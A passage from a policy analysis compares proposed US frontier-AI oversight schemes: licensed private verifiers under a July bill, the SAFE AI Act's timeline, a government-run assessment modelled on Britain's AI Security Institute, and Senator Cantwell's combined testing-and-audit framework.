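Government staff would not depend on developers for their income, but they would depend on politicians. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market and has resisted anything that might hold it back. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary, who also promotes American business, would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The leniency of state bank examiners suggests that dependence on politicians is a real danger. A fixed term for the Under Secretary would help.

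Neither route is fast. If the July bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its licence three months later, very large developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about ten new versions of its model in that time. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the market would take years to develop while the bill overrode state laws immediately, although Trahan's revision should reduce the second problem.

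Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, or in July 2028 on the same assumption. That is somewhat sooner, though Hashim still considers it the bill's biggest problem. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with so few developers to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Britain's experience partly supports this. The government set up what became the AI Security Institute in late 2023, and within about a year the institute was testing a leading model before release. But it tests models with the companies' consent, and hiring testers is easier than building an authority that can give orders and defend them in court.

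Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The same criticism applies to government evaluators if they can only write reports. A September paper she co-wrote also warned of capture and of rules that protect established companies.

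The two approaches can also work together. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework combines continuous testing by government and independent experts with independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Private firms could do the slow work of checking logs and procedures at every developer. A smaller government team could then repeat some of those checks and handle the weapons findings itself, because classified knowledge matters most there.
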